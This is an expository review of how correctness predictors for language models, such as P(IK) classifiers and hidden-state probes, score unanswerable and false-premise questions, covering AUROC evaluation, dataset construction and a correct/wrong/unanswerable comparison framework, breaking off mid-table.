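# Whether correctness predictors trained on answerable questions flag unanswerable and false-premise questions

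## How a model's chance of answering correctly is predicted

A language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. A correctness predictor estimates how likely the model is to answer a given question correctly. Developers use these estimates to decide whether a system should answer, decline to answer (abstain), look the matter up, or pass the question to a larger model. Some predictors use the model's output and the probabilities behind it, while others use the activations inside the model. Researchers train and test nearly all of them on questions with known answers, because otherwise they can't check whether the model was right.

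If a model reliably answers "In what year was Albert Einstein born?" with 1879, a good predictor should give that question a high score. "In what year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" looks similar, but his prize was in physics, so no year is correct. This is a false-premise question, meaning one that assumes something untrue. False-premise questions are a type of unanswerable question, which has no single determinate correct answer, or none that anyone could work out from the information given. The predictor still scores the Nobel question. If the score is high, the system goes ahead and the model may well supply a year. If the score is low, the system withholds an answer, which is the better outcome, but the predictor's training included nothing about prizes that people did not win. The problem is whether a predictor trained on questions like the first gives low scores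 to questions like the second.

### Ranking, threshold and calibration

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random question the model answers correctly than to a random question it answers wrongly. Suppose a predictor scores six questions before the model answers them. The three the model gets right had scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the three it gets wrong had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The correctly answered question has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

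The system answers only the questions that score above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it answers the questions scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, gets two of them right, and withholds a correct answer to the question scored 0.4.

A predictor is calibrated if its scores can be taken at face value as probabilities, so that the model correctly answers about 80% of the questions scored near 0.8. Halving all six scores doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but the scores then badly understate the model's chances, and a system with its threshold at 0.5 answers nothing. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, describes AUROC as "indifferent to calibration" for this reason.

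If the chemistry-prize question is added to the six with a score of 0.85, the system answers it, but the AUROC for correct against wrong stays at 0.89. The question has no right answer, so it belongs to neither the correct group nor the wrong one. Detecting this mistake requires a third group, made up of questions with no right answer, and a count of how many of them pass the threshold.

### Scores that come from the model's output

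A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The predictor that needs the least computation is answer-confidence, a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, along with the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the probabilities for the first token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average of their natural logarithms is about −0.34, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.71. Adding the logarithms instead would penalise long answers. Kadavath and colleagues chose the average because harder problems often need longer answers, so a sum would mix the effect of length with that of difficulty.

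To measure P(True), researchers have the model answer a question, then show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, P(True) separated right from wrong answers, and did so better in larger models, but without worked examples in the prompt the values clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on short-answer tasks. The prompt covers only the proposed answer and has no option for saying that the question itself is flawed.

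The third kind needs no answer at all. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a predicted chance of answering correctly, made from the question alone. The elicited version simply asks. Wagner's prompt is "Can you correctly answer the following question? Answer yes or no." The score compares the probabilities of the two replies:

P(IK) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and measures how well it predicts success on factual questions in Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The AUROC was 0.519 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), 0.739 at 3 billion, 0.724 at 7 billion and 0.819 at 32 billion. The smallest model's self-reports are therefore barely better than chance, while the larger models' are decent. *Query-Level Uncertainty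 in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same prompt but computes the probability of "Yes" at many layers and token positions and takes a weighted average. The paper reports that this method beats several existing ones and needs no training.

### Training a P(IK) classifier

A model may never have learned to give a useful reply when asked how likely it is to be correct. The alternative to asking is to record which questions the model answers correctly and train a classifier on that record, as Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022 with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Most later work uses a variation of their procedure.

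The first training questions came from TriviaQA, a large public set of trivia questions with accepted answers. The model generated 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities without favouring the likeliest token. The prompt began with ten example questions and answers, so that the model would reply in a form that a simple string comparison could mark. Each answer was then marked correct or incorrect. A question with 20 correct answers went into the training data 30 times, 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know".

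The classifier itself was an extra output, which they call a value head, attached to the language model and read at the last token of the question. They trained the head and the whole underlying model together on these labels. If the classifier's output for our example question is p, the part of the training loss due to that question is

−20 ln(p) − 10 ln(1 − p)

and this is smallest when p = 20/30. The copies are a convenience, and in effect the label is the fraction of sampled answers that were correct. A question on which all 30 attempts fail pulls p towards 0.

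The 52-billion-parameter classifier, trained only on trivia, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out TriviaQA questions, and its scores were very well calibrated. Its AUROC was lower on most other answerable tasks: 0.606 on a story-completion set, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on school mathematics problems. On simple arithmetic it was higher, at 0.928.

The label measures how often a model answers correctly, which usually indicates knowledge, but a model can also get a high label by guessing when a question has many correct answers. A footnote in the study gives an example proposed by Owain Evans, a researcher who commented on the work, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random will be right about three times in four and get a label near 0.75 without knowing which integers are composite.

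### The question-only probe

Fine-tuning an entire model to obtain one score takes a lot of compute and changes the model being studied. Current work more often uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states of the unchanged model. A hidden state is the vector of activations at a given layer and word position. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a particularly simple probe and tested it on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

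The model reads three worked examples and then a question, and the researchers save the hidden state at the question's last token, before any of the answer exists. Next the model answers, this time at temperature 0, so that it always picks the likeliest token, and the researchers mark the answer against the accepted one. They count a reply of "I don't know" as incorrect (such replies turned out to have very low scores). After thousands of questions they average the hidden states that preceded correct answers, average those that preceded incorrect answers, and subtract:

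w = μ(correct) − μ(incorrect)

For a new question with hidden state h, the score is its position along that line, measured from the midpoint m between the two averages:

score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

The predictor requires almost no fitting, and as few as 160 training questions gave stable results. Its score is a position along a line, not a probability, so it is evaluated by AUROC. The layer was chosen on a separate portion of TriviaQA, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the model.

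The probe had AUROCs between 0.734 and 0.826 across the six models when trained and tested on TriviaQA. The direction learned from trivia also worked on other factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.880 for naming a city's country and 0.680 to 0.825 for the birth years of notable people. It was near chance on school mathematics problems (0.499 to 0.601).

The probe was compared with classifiers that had no access to the model's activations. These were trained to predict success from a vector of the question's text, produced by a separate commercial embedding model. On TriviaQA, the text-based logistic regression beat the probe for five of the six models, and a non-linear version beat it for all six. Much of whether a model will answer a trivia question correctly can therefore be predicted from the question alone. Outside trivia, the probe did better. For Llama 3.3 70B on the cities questions,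 the probe scored 0.880 and the text-based logistic regression 0.672. The hidden state contains useful information that the question's wording does not, and this information generalizes better to other kinds of questions.

### What happens when no answer is correct

Both procedures rely on marking answers against a list of accepted ones, and the question about Einstein's chemistry prize has no accepted answers. If a researcher leaves such questions out, the classifier trains on nothing like them. If the researcher includes them and runs the string comparison, every answer fails and is labelled 0 by convention. A wrong answer about a real fact too obscure for the model gets the same label. So does a reply that says Einstein never won the chemistry prize, because that string is not on the list either.

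TriviaQA is a trivia set and contains only answerable questions, so the classifier's score on an unanswerable question is extrapolation. The probe's direction w comes from two averages, both taken over answerable questions. Every hidden state has a position along w, so the probe also scores unanswerable questions, but nothing in the fitting pushes those scores towards the low end. If the hidden states of unanswerable questions differ from the rest in a direction at right angles to w, that difference does not affect the score, however large it is.

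The researchers are mostly open about this limit. Chen and colleagues confine their study to questions with "definite and clear-cut answers", and Cencerrado and colleagues list questions with ambiguous answers among the things a single true-or-false label cannot capture. The 2022 study did not test its P(IK) classifier on unanswerable questions. Its nearest experiment replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, whether the prompt contained five examples or twenty. The experiment tested the model's choices, not a trained predictor, but the result is a bad sign for any score that relies on the model to reject every option.

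### Familiarity, or an answer within reach

The score a predictor gives an unanswerable question depends on what it learned from the answerable ones. Two accounts of what it learned are both consistent with a high AUROC on trivia.

According to the familiarity account, the predictor has learned how well known the things in a question are, or how hard such questions generally are. Models answer questions about famous people correctly more often, so the predictor gives those questions higher scores. If so, its scores for unanswerable questions should depend on their subject matter. The question about Einstein's chemistry prize should score high, because Einstein is famous and questions about prize years are common, while a question about an invented country should score low.

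On the other account, the predictor has learned whether the model can produce the answer. An unanswerable question should then score low whatever its subject, because there is no answer to retrieve. But a model can easily produce "1921" for the chemistry-prize question, because Einstein's physics prize was for that year. If the predictor measures how readily the model produces any answer, this question will still score high. Trivia training gives the predictor no examples of questions where an answer comes readily but none could be right.

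Suggestive evidence supports the familiarity account. Among the answers Cencerrado and colleagues' probe scored highest for one model, Mistral 7B, the correct birth years were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which fits either account. But the highest-scoring wrong answers included the birth year of A. A. Milne, which the model missed by ten years. The familiarity account would predict a high score for a well-known name even when the date is wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, separates familiarity from the ability to answer more systematically. A statistic computed from the activations distinguished well-known from unknown names even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Yet by the strictest marking, that model answered none of 42 questions about the well-known names correctly, while the 11-billion-parameter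 model answered 19. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, likewise found that probes separate real from fabricated entities before the model writes anything, but that detectors applied after the answer were on average better at predicting actual errors.

These probes were trained to detect familiarity, so they show that the signal exists but not that a correctness predictor relies on it. Evidence about stated confidence comes a little closer to showing such reliance. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings with the entity's fame and with whether the model had the particular fact right beforehand. For GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, fame predicted the rating better. For Claude, the two predicted it about equally well, with correlations of 0.384 and 0.387. Among obscure items, knowing the fact still raised confidence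 but explained only about 2% of the variation in it.

Fu and colleagues draw on a similar account of people from the psychologist Asher Koriat, who argued that the feeling of knowing is inferred from whatever cues come to mind, not read directly from memory. They do not claim that language models work this way, but one of their results points in that direction. When they trained seven models on new facts, accuracy rose in all of them, but the AUROC of elicited P(IK) fell in six. The worst case was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it fell from 0.739 to about chance. If the yes-or-no reply were a direct reading of what the model can answer, its AUROC should not have fallen as accuracy rose.

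P(IK) responds to the presence of an answer. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the trained classifier gave 18%. When they placed the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it gave 78%. Their experiment with hints for mathematics problems is stronger evidence, because the article may have raised the score only by making rodeo halls of fame more familiar, whereas hints for a different problem lowered the score, which extra text alone should not do. Scores were also lower with hints that led to a wrong answer than with good hints, though the bad hints partly misled the classifier.

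Kadavath and colleagues also tested directly whether P(IK) is about the model or about the question. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with identical architecture but different training text, and trained a P(IK) classifier for each. Then they looked only at the TriviaQA questions that one model got right and the other wrong, 650 for A and 826 for B. Kadavath and colleagues report these average scores:

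| Who answered correctly | Mean score from A's classifier | Mean score from B's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A but not B (650 questions) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B but not A (826 questions) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each classifier favours its own model's successes by about six percentage points. A measure of question difficulty alone would not show this pattern, so the classifiers capture something model-specific. But six points is a small gap, since the questions were chosen because the two models differ on them. In a second experiment, each model was trained to predict the other's record. Model A's successes were predicted equally well from either model (AUROC 0.863), while B's were predicted somewhat better from B (0.872) than from A (0.846).

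In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's, using three newer open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On complete test sets, the two kinds of probe predicted the model's correctness about equally well. They attribute this to agreement between the models. On factual questions, any two of them are both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that predicts one model's correctness also predicts much of the other's. On questions where the models disagreed, probes on a model's own hidden states did about 5% better on factual questions and no better on mathematics.

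Most of what these predictors have learned is therefore also present in another model's activations. This suggests that the signal mostly reflects familiarity or general difficulty, but does not prove it, because models trained on much the same text tend to lack the same facts. Neither study included questions without an answer.

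## Kinds of question that have no single correct answer

*Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes questions with a definite answer that a particular model may not know from questions with no definite answer for anyone. The first kind includes A. A. Milne's birth year, which Mistral 7B missed by ten years. A better model, or the same model with an encyclopedia, would get it right. The second kind includes the year Einstein won the chemistry prize. He never won one, so no improvement to the model will produce a correct year.

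Whether a question is unanswerable depends only on the question and any text that comes with it, so it is the same for every model, whereas ignorance also depends on the model. Some unanswerable questions presumably have an answer that nobody can obtain, such as whether life exists elsewhere in the universe. For marking replies, these can be treated as questions with no answer.

### Six kinds, with examples

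A known unknown is a question whose answer nobody has. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) collects such questions, along with some others, in a dataset called KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions). The dataset includes "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" and "Is there a physics theory that can explain everything?"

The answer to a subjective question depends on the person answering. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces SelfAware, a dataset that includes a question about whether you would prefer a trip into space or to the bottom of the sea. People can truthfully give different answers, and no discovery would make one answer right for everyone.

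*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) defines false-premise questions by treating a question as a request for the missing part of a fact, which may rest on other facts that the question assumes. "How many eyes does the sun have?" requests a number and assumes that the sun has eyes, which is false. "Does the sun have eyes?" is not a false-premise question, because it asks whether the sun has eyes without assuming it, and the answer is no.

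A question about an invented thing is strictly a false-premise question too, because it assumes the thing exists. Hu and colleagues include "What's the most common color of human's wings?" in their set. But invented names are a separate difficulty. A model can reject the question about Einstein's chemistry prize if it has learned enough about Einstein. It has learned nothing about either an invented town or a real town too small to appear in its training text, so the two are hard to tell apart. For *REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), paid writers made up people, places and events, including a ransomware attack on a "Greenfield University".

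An ambiguous question has several reasonable readings with different answers. KUQ gives the example "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" Such questions are common. According to *ASQA* (2022), a dataset of long answers to ambiguous questions, at least one annotator found ambiguity in 7,207 of the 14,042 questions in an earlier collection, AmbigQA. The annotators listed between 2 and 46 readings for each of these questions.

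Finally, a question may lack information that the answer depends on. In one problem from *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024), Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, Mark has 50% more than Eric, and the solver must find their total. The total is 4E + 8, where E is Eric's points, but the problem never gives E. In reading comprehension, the passage may lack the needed information. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) pairs "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" with a paragraph that mentions a 1937 whaling treaty but not its name.

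These kinds overlap, and datasets mix them. The watermelon question could equally count as missing information, since it doesn't specify which watermelon. KUQ has 520 questions with false assumptions and 577 ambiguous ones, together nearly a third of its unanswerable half, so a score on all of KUQ doesn't measure performance on known unknowns alone.

### The present king of France

Philosophers have argued over false premises for more than a century. In 1905 Bertrand Russell analyzed the sentence "the present king of France is bald" as claiming that France has exactly one king and that he is bald. France was a republic, so on this analysis the sentence was false. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that a speaker who uses the phrase "the present king of France" presupposes that there is a king but does not claim it. If there is no king, the speaker has said nothing true or false.

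Another of Hu and colleagues' questions is "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" A direct answer such as "1998" amounts to the statement that the year in which Zuckerberg started Google is 1998. Russell would call that statement false, and Strawson would say it is neither true nor false. The same goes for every other year, so the question has no true direct answer. But "Zuckerberg did not start Google" is true on both views, so a grader can accept it as correct without taking sides, even though it doesn't answer the question as asked. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *CREPE* and trace it to Kaplan, who argued in 1978 that the adequate response to such a question is to deny the presupposition.

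The dispute between Russell and Strawson does matter for yes-or-no questions, which make up 8.5% of Hu and colleagues' false-premise set. One example is whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. On a Russellian analysis, "tigers' eggs are bigger" is false, so a bare "no" can pass as a true denial, although it leaves the impression that tigers lay small eggs. For Strawson, "no" is as defective as "yes". Both philosophers would agree with Hu and colleagues in marking a reply wrong if it says no and then describes the eggs as smaller, but a grader still needs a rule for the bare "no".

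### What a grader should accept

Each kind of unanswerable question calls for a different reply. For a known unknown, the model should say that nobody knows. For a false premise, it should correct the premise, and for an ambiguous question, it should ask which reading the user means or answer each one. "I don't know" is a safe reply to all of these, but it's also the right reply to an answerable question whose answer the model doesn't know, such as an obscure person's birth year. Grading that accepts only "I don't know" therefore doesn't show whether the model recognised that the question had no answer.

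Existing graders differ a lot in which replies they accept. Yin and colleagues measure how closely a reply resembles a set of sentences expressing uncertainty, so "Zuckerberg did not start Google", which expresses none, would probably fail. Sun and colleagues use a similar test but also accept a formula containing an unknown, such as 4E + 8. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, reward a model on unanswerable mathematics only if its final answer is exactly "I don't know." Yu and colleagues ask models to write out the false presupposition and its correction. Users seem to want corrections too. In a preference study in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021), people preferred replies that pointed out the failed presupposition to the replies that existing systems would ideally give.

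The grading rule affects how to read a correctness predictor's score. Under string matching, a high score for a false-premise question is always a mistake. Under a grader that accepts corrections, a model that reliably corrects false premises will usually be right, so a high score is a good prediction. A system that withholds replies with low scores may also withhold useful corrections. A test of a predictor on such questions therefore has to specify what counts as correct, and it should record separately whether the question has a direct answer and whether the model's reply was good.

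### Hard cases

The answer to a question may become known after a dataset is labeled, so whether a question is answerable can depend on when it is asked. SelfAware's "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" will have an answer in 2050. KUQ's stock question will not, because "in 10 years" always means ten years after the question is asked. Once an answer is known, a model trained only on earlier text merely lacks it, and a test that keeps the old label will count a correct answer as a failure to abstain. *Reverse Question Answering* (2024), a study in which language models write questions, includes "How old was the world's oldest tortoise, Jonathan, when he passed away in 2022?" Jonathan outlived 2022, so the premise will stay false. Without the year, the question would become answerable on the day he dies.

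In these datasets, whether a question is labeled answerable depends on the passage paired with it. The 1937 whaling treaty has a name, and the question about it is unanswerable only because Rajpurkar and colleagues' paragraph doesn't give that name. Without the paragraph, it is an ordinary hard question. The question about Greenfield University is answerable from its document, but without the document it is a question about an invented thing. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions from two datasets and found that some had answers elsewhere on the web, which the search for a source article had missed.

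A premise can also be false on one reading and harmless on another. CREPE, Yu and colleagues' dataset, includes the question "How do executives hold board of director positions at multiple fortune 500 companies?" The writer may assume that directors run companies day to day, or may only wonder how they find the time. Yu and colleagues treat a presupposition as whatever the speaker expects both parties to take for granted, so the wording alone doesn't determine whether the question has a false one. They resolve disagreements between annotators by majority vote. Two people who judged CREPE questions by searching the web, without the comments that the labels rely on, reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of only 70.9 out of 100. About a third of the errors that Yu and colleagues examined came from ambiguity. When a predictor disagrees with such a label,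 that is weak evidence that the predictor is wrong.

The last case is a question that no human can answer but a future model might, such as KUQ's question about a theory of everything. If a model finds such a theory and physicists confirm it, the question will stop being a known unknown. Until then, no grader can mark an attempt, and abstaining remains the sensible reply. By contrast, greater ability will not create an answer to a subjective or false-premise question. A label of "unanswerable" can also just reflect the limits of the person who assigned it. When two members of Shi's team reviewed competition problems that a language model had altered to make them unsolvable, their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

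### How researchers built the datasets

If answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, a classifier that separates them may have learned to recognise either answerability or the source. Its score alone isn't enough to tell which.

The problem is worst in SelfAware and KUQ. For SelfAware, Yin and colleagues gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts, who could use search engines, judged each question independently, and the researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. For the answerable questions, they chose those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, they found five categories: no scientific consensus (25%), imagination, meaning speculation about the future (15%), completely subjective (27%), too many variables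 (10%) and philosophical (23%). These categories only partly match the six kinds above. "Too many variables" refers to mathematics problems with missing information, and the philosophical example, about why God was born from nothingness, has a premise that many people would reject.

Amayuelas and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write KUQ's unanswerable questions. Each worker received a category and examples, wrote a question and explained why its answer was unknown. Three workers then confirmed the category by majority vote. The answerable questions came from the same three sets that Yin and colleagues used, again matched by similarity of meaning. This matching doesn't remove differences in style. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using only the question's words separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 in both datasets.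 Kadavath and colleagues and Cencerrado and colleagues trained their predictors on TriviaQA, one of the three sets, so a low score from such a predictor on SelfAware's unanswerable questions could mean only that the questions don't look like trivia.

For CREPE, Yu and colleagues took questions with and without false presuppositions from the same source, "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions contained a false presupposition. One asks how any action happens if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, which wrongly assumes that both forces act on the same object. The annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and recorded a false presupposition if the comment identified one. A question is therefore labeled as having no false presupposition if it has one that the comment doesn't mention.

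Hu and colleagues deliberately used artificial questions in their dataset, FalseQA. Twenty annotators wrote questions with obvious false premises, covering eight types of error, and then edited each question as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became the same request about Bill Gates. Some edits were larger, such as changing a question about a tennis match in the 1200s to one about the 2021 French Open. The two questions in a pair generally have the same writer and most of the same words. FalseQA's false premises are much easier to reject than CREPE's.

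(QA)² (Question Answering with Questionable Assumptions) is a dataset of search-engine queries, half of which contain a false presupposition. *PreWoMe* (2023), a study of prompting methods, used only the 285 questions with false presuppositions from the main test split. This test shows how models handle false premises, but not how well they distinguish them from true ones.

The answerable and unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are about the same paragraphs but were written at different times. Rajpurkar and colleagues started with existing answerable questions, showed them to crowdworkers as models, and paid the crowdworkers to write new questions that the paragraphs could not answer. Each new question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. These requirements made the test harder. The best system reached an F1 score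 of 67.6 on it, against 83.0 and 89.6 on two versions with automatically generated unanswerable questions. In a check of 100 questions labeled unanswerable, 7 were answerable.

MuSiQue gives the tightest control. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built its 25,000 questions to need facts from two to four paragraphs, and added unanswerable versions in a fuller release. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, made unanswerable contexts by filling each gap in the supporting text with the most similar paragraph available. Kamiński and colleagues go further and make minimal pairs, in which the same question appears once with its supporting paragraphs and once with one of them replaced, so its wording gives no clue to whether it can be answered.

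The unanswerable problems in both mathematics sets are altered versions of solvable ones. For UMWP (Unanswerable Math Word Problem), two annotators edited problems from four school-level collections, and Sun and colleagues kept an edited problem only if three volunteers agreed that it was unanswerable. Of the edits, 49% make a quantity vague, for example by replacing a number with "some", and another 32% remove a necessary fact. For SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini model alter competition problems. In one, it replaced the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 with a set of "some positive integers". About 87% of the o3-mini alterations they checked made the problem unanswerable, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. The training portion therefore probably contains a fair number of solvable problems, but people verified the whole test set.

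| Dataset | Unanswerable or false-premise questions | Answerable questions | Do both groups share a source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 1,032 | 2,337 | No: websites against existing question sets |
| KUQ | 3,437 | 3,447 | No: crowdworkers against existing question sets |
| CREPE | 2,202 | 6,264 | Yes: one Reddit forum |
| FalseQA | 2,365 | 2,365 | Yes: edited pairs |
| (QA)² | 301 | 301 | Yes: search queries |
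| SQuAD 2.0 | 53,775 | 97,279 | In part: same passages, separate writing |
| MuSiQue (Slobodkin and colleagues' test set) | 1,316 | 1,950 | Yes: same collection, altered passages |
| UMWP | 2,600 | 2,600 | Yes: edited problems |
| SUM | 246 in the verified test set | The original competition problems | Yes: edited problems |

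## Correct, wrong and unanswerable: measuring whether a predictor flags a question

Marking a model's answers to the answerable questions in a dataset sorts the whole dataset into three groups, which Wagner labels C, W and U. C contains the answerable questions the model gets right, W the answerable questions it gets wrong, and U the unanswerable questions. For Mistral 7B, the question about Charles Darwin's birth year is in C, the one about A. A. Milne's birth year is in W, and the one about the year of Einstein's chemistry prize is in U.

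Each pair of groups has its own AUROC. The C–W AUROC is the standard test of a correctness predictor. The C–U AUROC is the probability that a random question from C scores higher than a random question from U, and the W–U AUROC is the same probability for a random question from W.

### Why C–U is the comparison that matters

A system uses the predictor's score to decide which questions to answer, and it should answer only those in C. The predictor flags an unanswerable question by scoring it below the questions in C, so C–U measures flagging. The order of W and U doesn't affect the decision, because the system should withhold its answer to both. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, treat W and U as separate reasons to abstain, but a correctness predictor estimates the chance of being right, which is low in both cases.

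A correctness predictor and an answerability detector (a score trained on the labels "answerable" and "unanswerable") therefore have different ideal results. In the table, each perfect score is assumed to take only two values, and a tie counts as half.

| Score | C–W | C–U | W–U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect correctness predictor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Perfect answerability detector | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

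In practice, a question that a model answers correctly in 10 of 30 attempts may be placed in W. Its P(IK) should still be about 0.33, while the chemistry-prize question should get 0. A good correctness predictor can therefore have a W–U figure somewhat above 0.5, but predicting correctness well does not require a figure of 1.0.

C–U is 1.0 in both rows, so a high C–U figure doesn't show what kind of score produced it. Researchers have to state which labels they used to train the score. Wagner fits the same kind of regression to the same hidden states twice, once with the labels "correct" and "wrong" and once with "answerable" and "unanswerable". Only the first regression is a correctness predictor, and a high figure for the second is no evidence about the first. A researcher who adds unanswerable questions to the training set and labels them as failures gets a mixture of the two.

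Training an answerability detector gives correctly and wrongly answered questions the same label, so its failure to separate them might reflect the labels. Wagner checked this by training a detector only on correctly answered and unanswerable questions, and it still scored wrongly answered questions much like correctly answered ones.

### What happens when C and W are pooled

Papers usually compare all the answerable questions, C and W together, with U. This is the right test for an answerability detector, and Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) use it for that purpose in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. But researchers also apply it to uncertainty scores. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) assumes that questions a model finds difficult are likely to be unanswerable, and then measures how well uncertainty separates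 answerable from unanswerable questions. This test penalizes a method for giving a difficult answerable question a low confidence score, even though that score is appropriate.

The size of this penalty follows from the definition of AUROC. Let a be the model's accuracy on the answerable questions. Draw one answerable question and one unanswerable question at random. The answerable question comes from C with probability a, and its chance of scoring higher is then the C–U figure. With probability 1 − a it comes from W, and the chance is the W–U figure. Adding the two cases gives

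AUROC(answerable, U) = a × AUROC(C, U) + (1 − a) × AUROC(W, U)

Suppose a predictor has a C–U figure of 0.75 and a W–U figure of 0.45. If the model answers 30% of the answerable questions correctly, the pooled figure is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.54, which is close to chance. If the answerable questions are easier and the model gets 80% right, the pooled figure rises to 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.69, even though the predictor flags unanswerable questions equally well in both tests.

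A perfect correctness predictor, with 1.0 on C–U and 0.5 on W–U instead of 0.75 and 0.45, would have a pooled figure of only 0.65 at 30% accuracy. Accuracy this low is common in the relevant experiments. Wagner's five models answered between 28% and 42% of the answerable SelfAware questions correctly, so W–U gets more than half the weight in a pooled figure.

The identity also shows that a reader can't recover the exact C–U and W–U figures from a pooled figure, even if they know the model's accuracy. If a paper reports a pooled figure of 0.65 and the model's accuracy is 30%, C–U could be 1.0 with W–U at 0.5, or both could be 0.65. C–U could also be 0.30 with W–U at 0.80, which would mean the predictor usually scores unanswerable questions higher than the ones the model gets right. At 90% accuracy, the same pooled figure puts C–U between 0.61 and 0.72.

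Image recognition has the same problem, and published figures there let us check the identity on real data. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, trained an image classifier on 100 categories, then mixed in pictures from outside them, which serve as U. They scored each picture with the classifier's own probabilities. The correct-against-unknown AUROC was 0.8469, the wrong-against-unknown AUROC was 0.5064, and the classifier's accuracy was 73.28%. The identity gives 0.7328 × 0.8469 + 0.2672 × 0.5064 = 0.7559, which is exactly the pooled AUROC they report. Better training had raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.41% to 73.28%, the correct-against-unknown AUROC by 0.03 and the pooled AUROC by 0.07. Over half of the apparent gain in detecting unknown pictures therefore came from having fewer wrong answers in the pool.

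The alternative is to compare C with W and U together. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposes this for image classifiers, and Cen and colleagues adopt it. This comparison matches the system's decision, since the system should accept C. But the combined AUROC is the average of the C–W and C–U AUROCs, weighted by the sizes of W and U, so it can be high even when the predictor fails on unanswerable questions. In an invented example where the AUROC is 0.85 for C–W and 0.55 for C–U, and there are nine times as many W questions as U questions, the combined AUROC is 0.82.

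Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, test uncertainty scores on a similar mixture. They want uncertainty to be low for correct answers and high for both wrong answers and questions too vague to answer. Their measure removes the most uncertain questions step by step, up to 75% of them, and compares the improvement in the remaining answers with what a perfect ranking would achieve. They also report the measure on the clear questions alone, which shows whether a method performs poorly even without the vague ones. They count a request for clarification as a correct reply, so low uncertainty on a vague question can be right, as it can be when a reply corrects a false premise.

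### Approval rate

Developers normally set a system's threshold using answerable questions, where they can check the answers. The approval rate is the share of unanswerable questions that score above that threshold.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, of which 480 are in C, 320 in W and 200 in U. All the numbers here are invented.

| Group | Questions | Share above the threshold | Questions answered |
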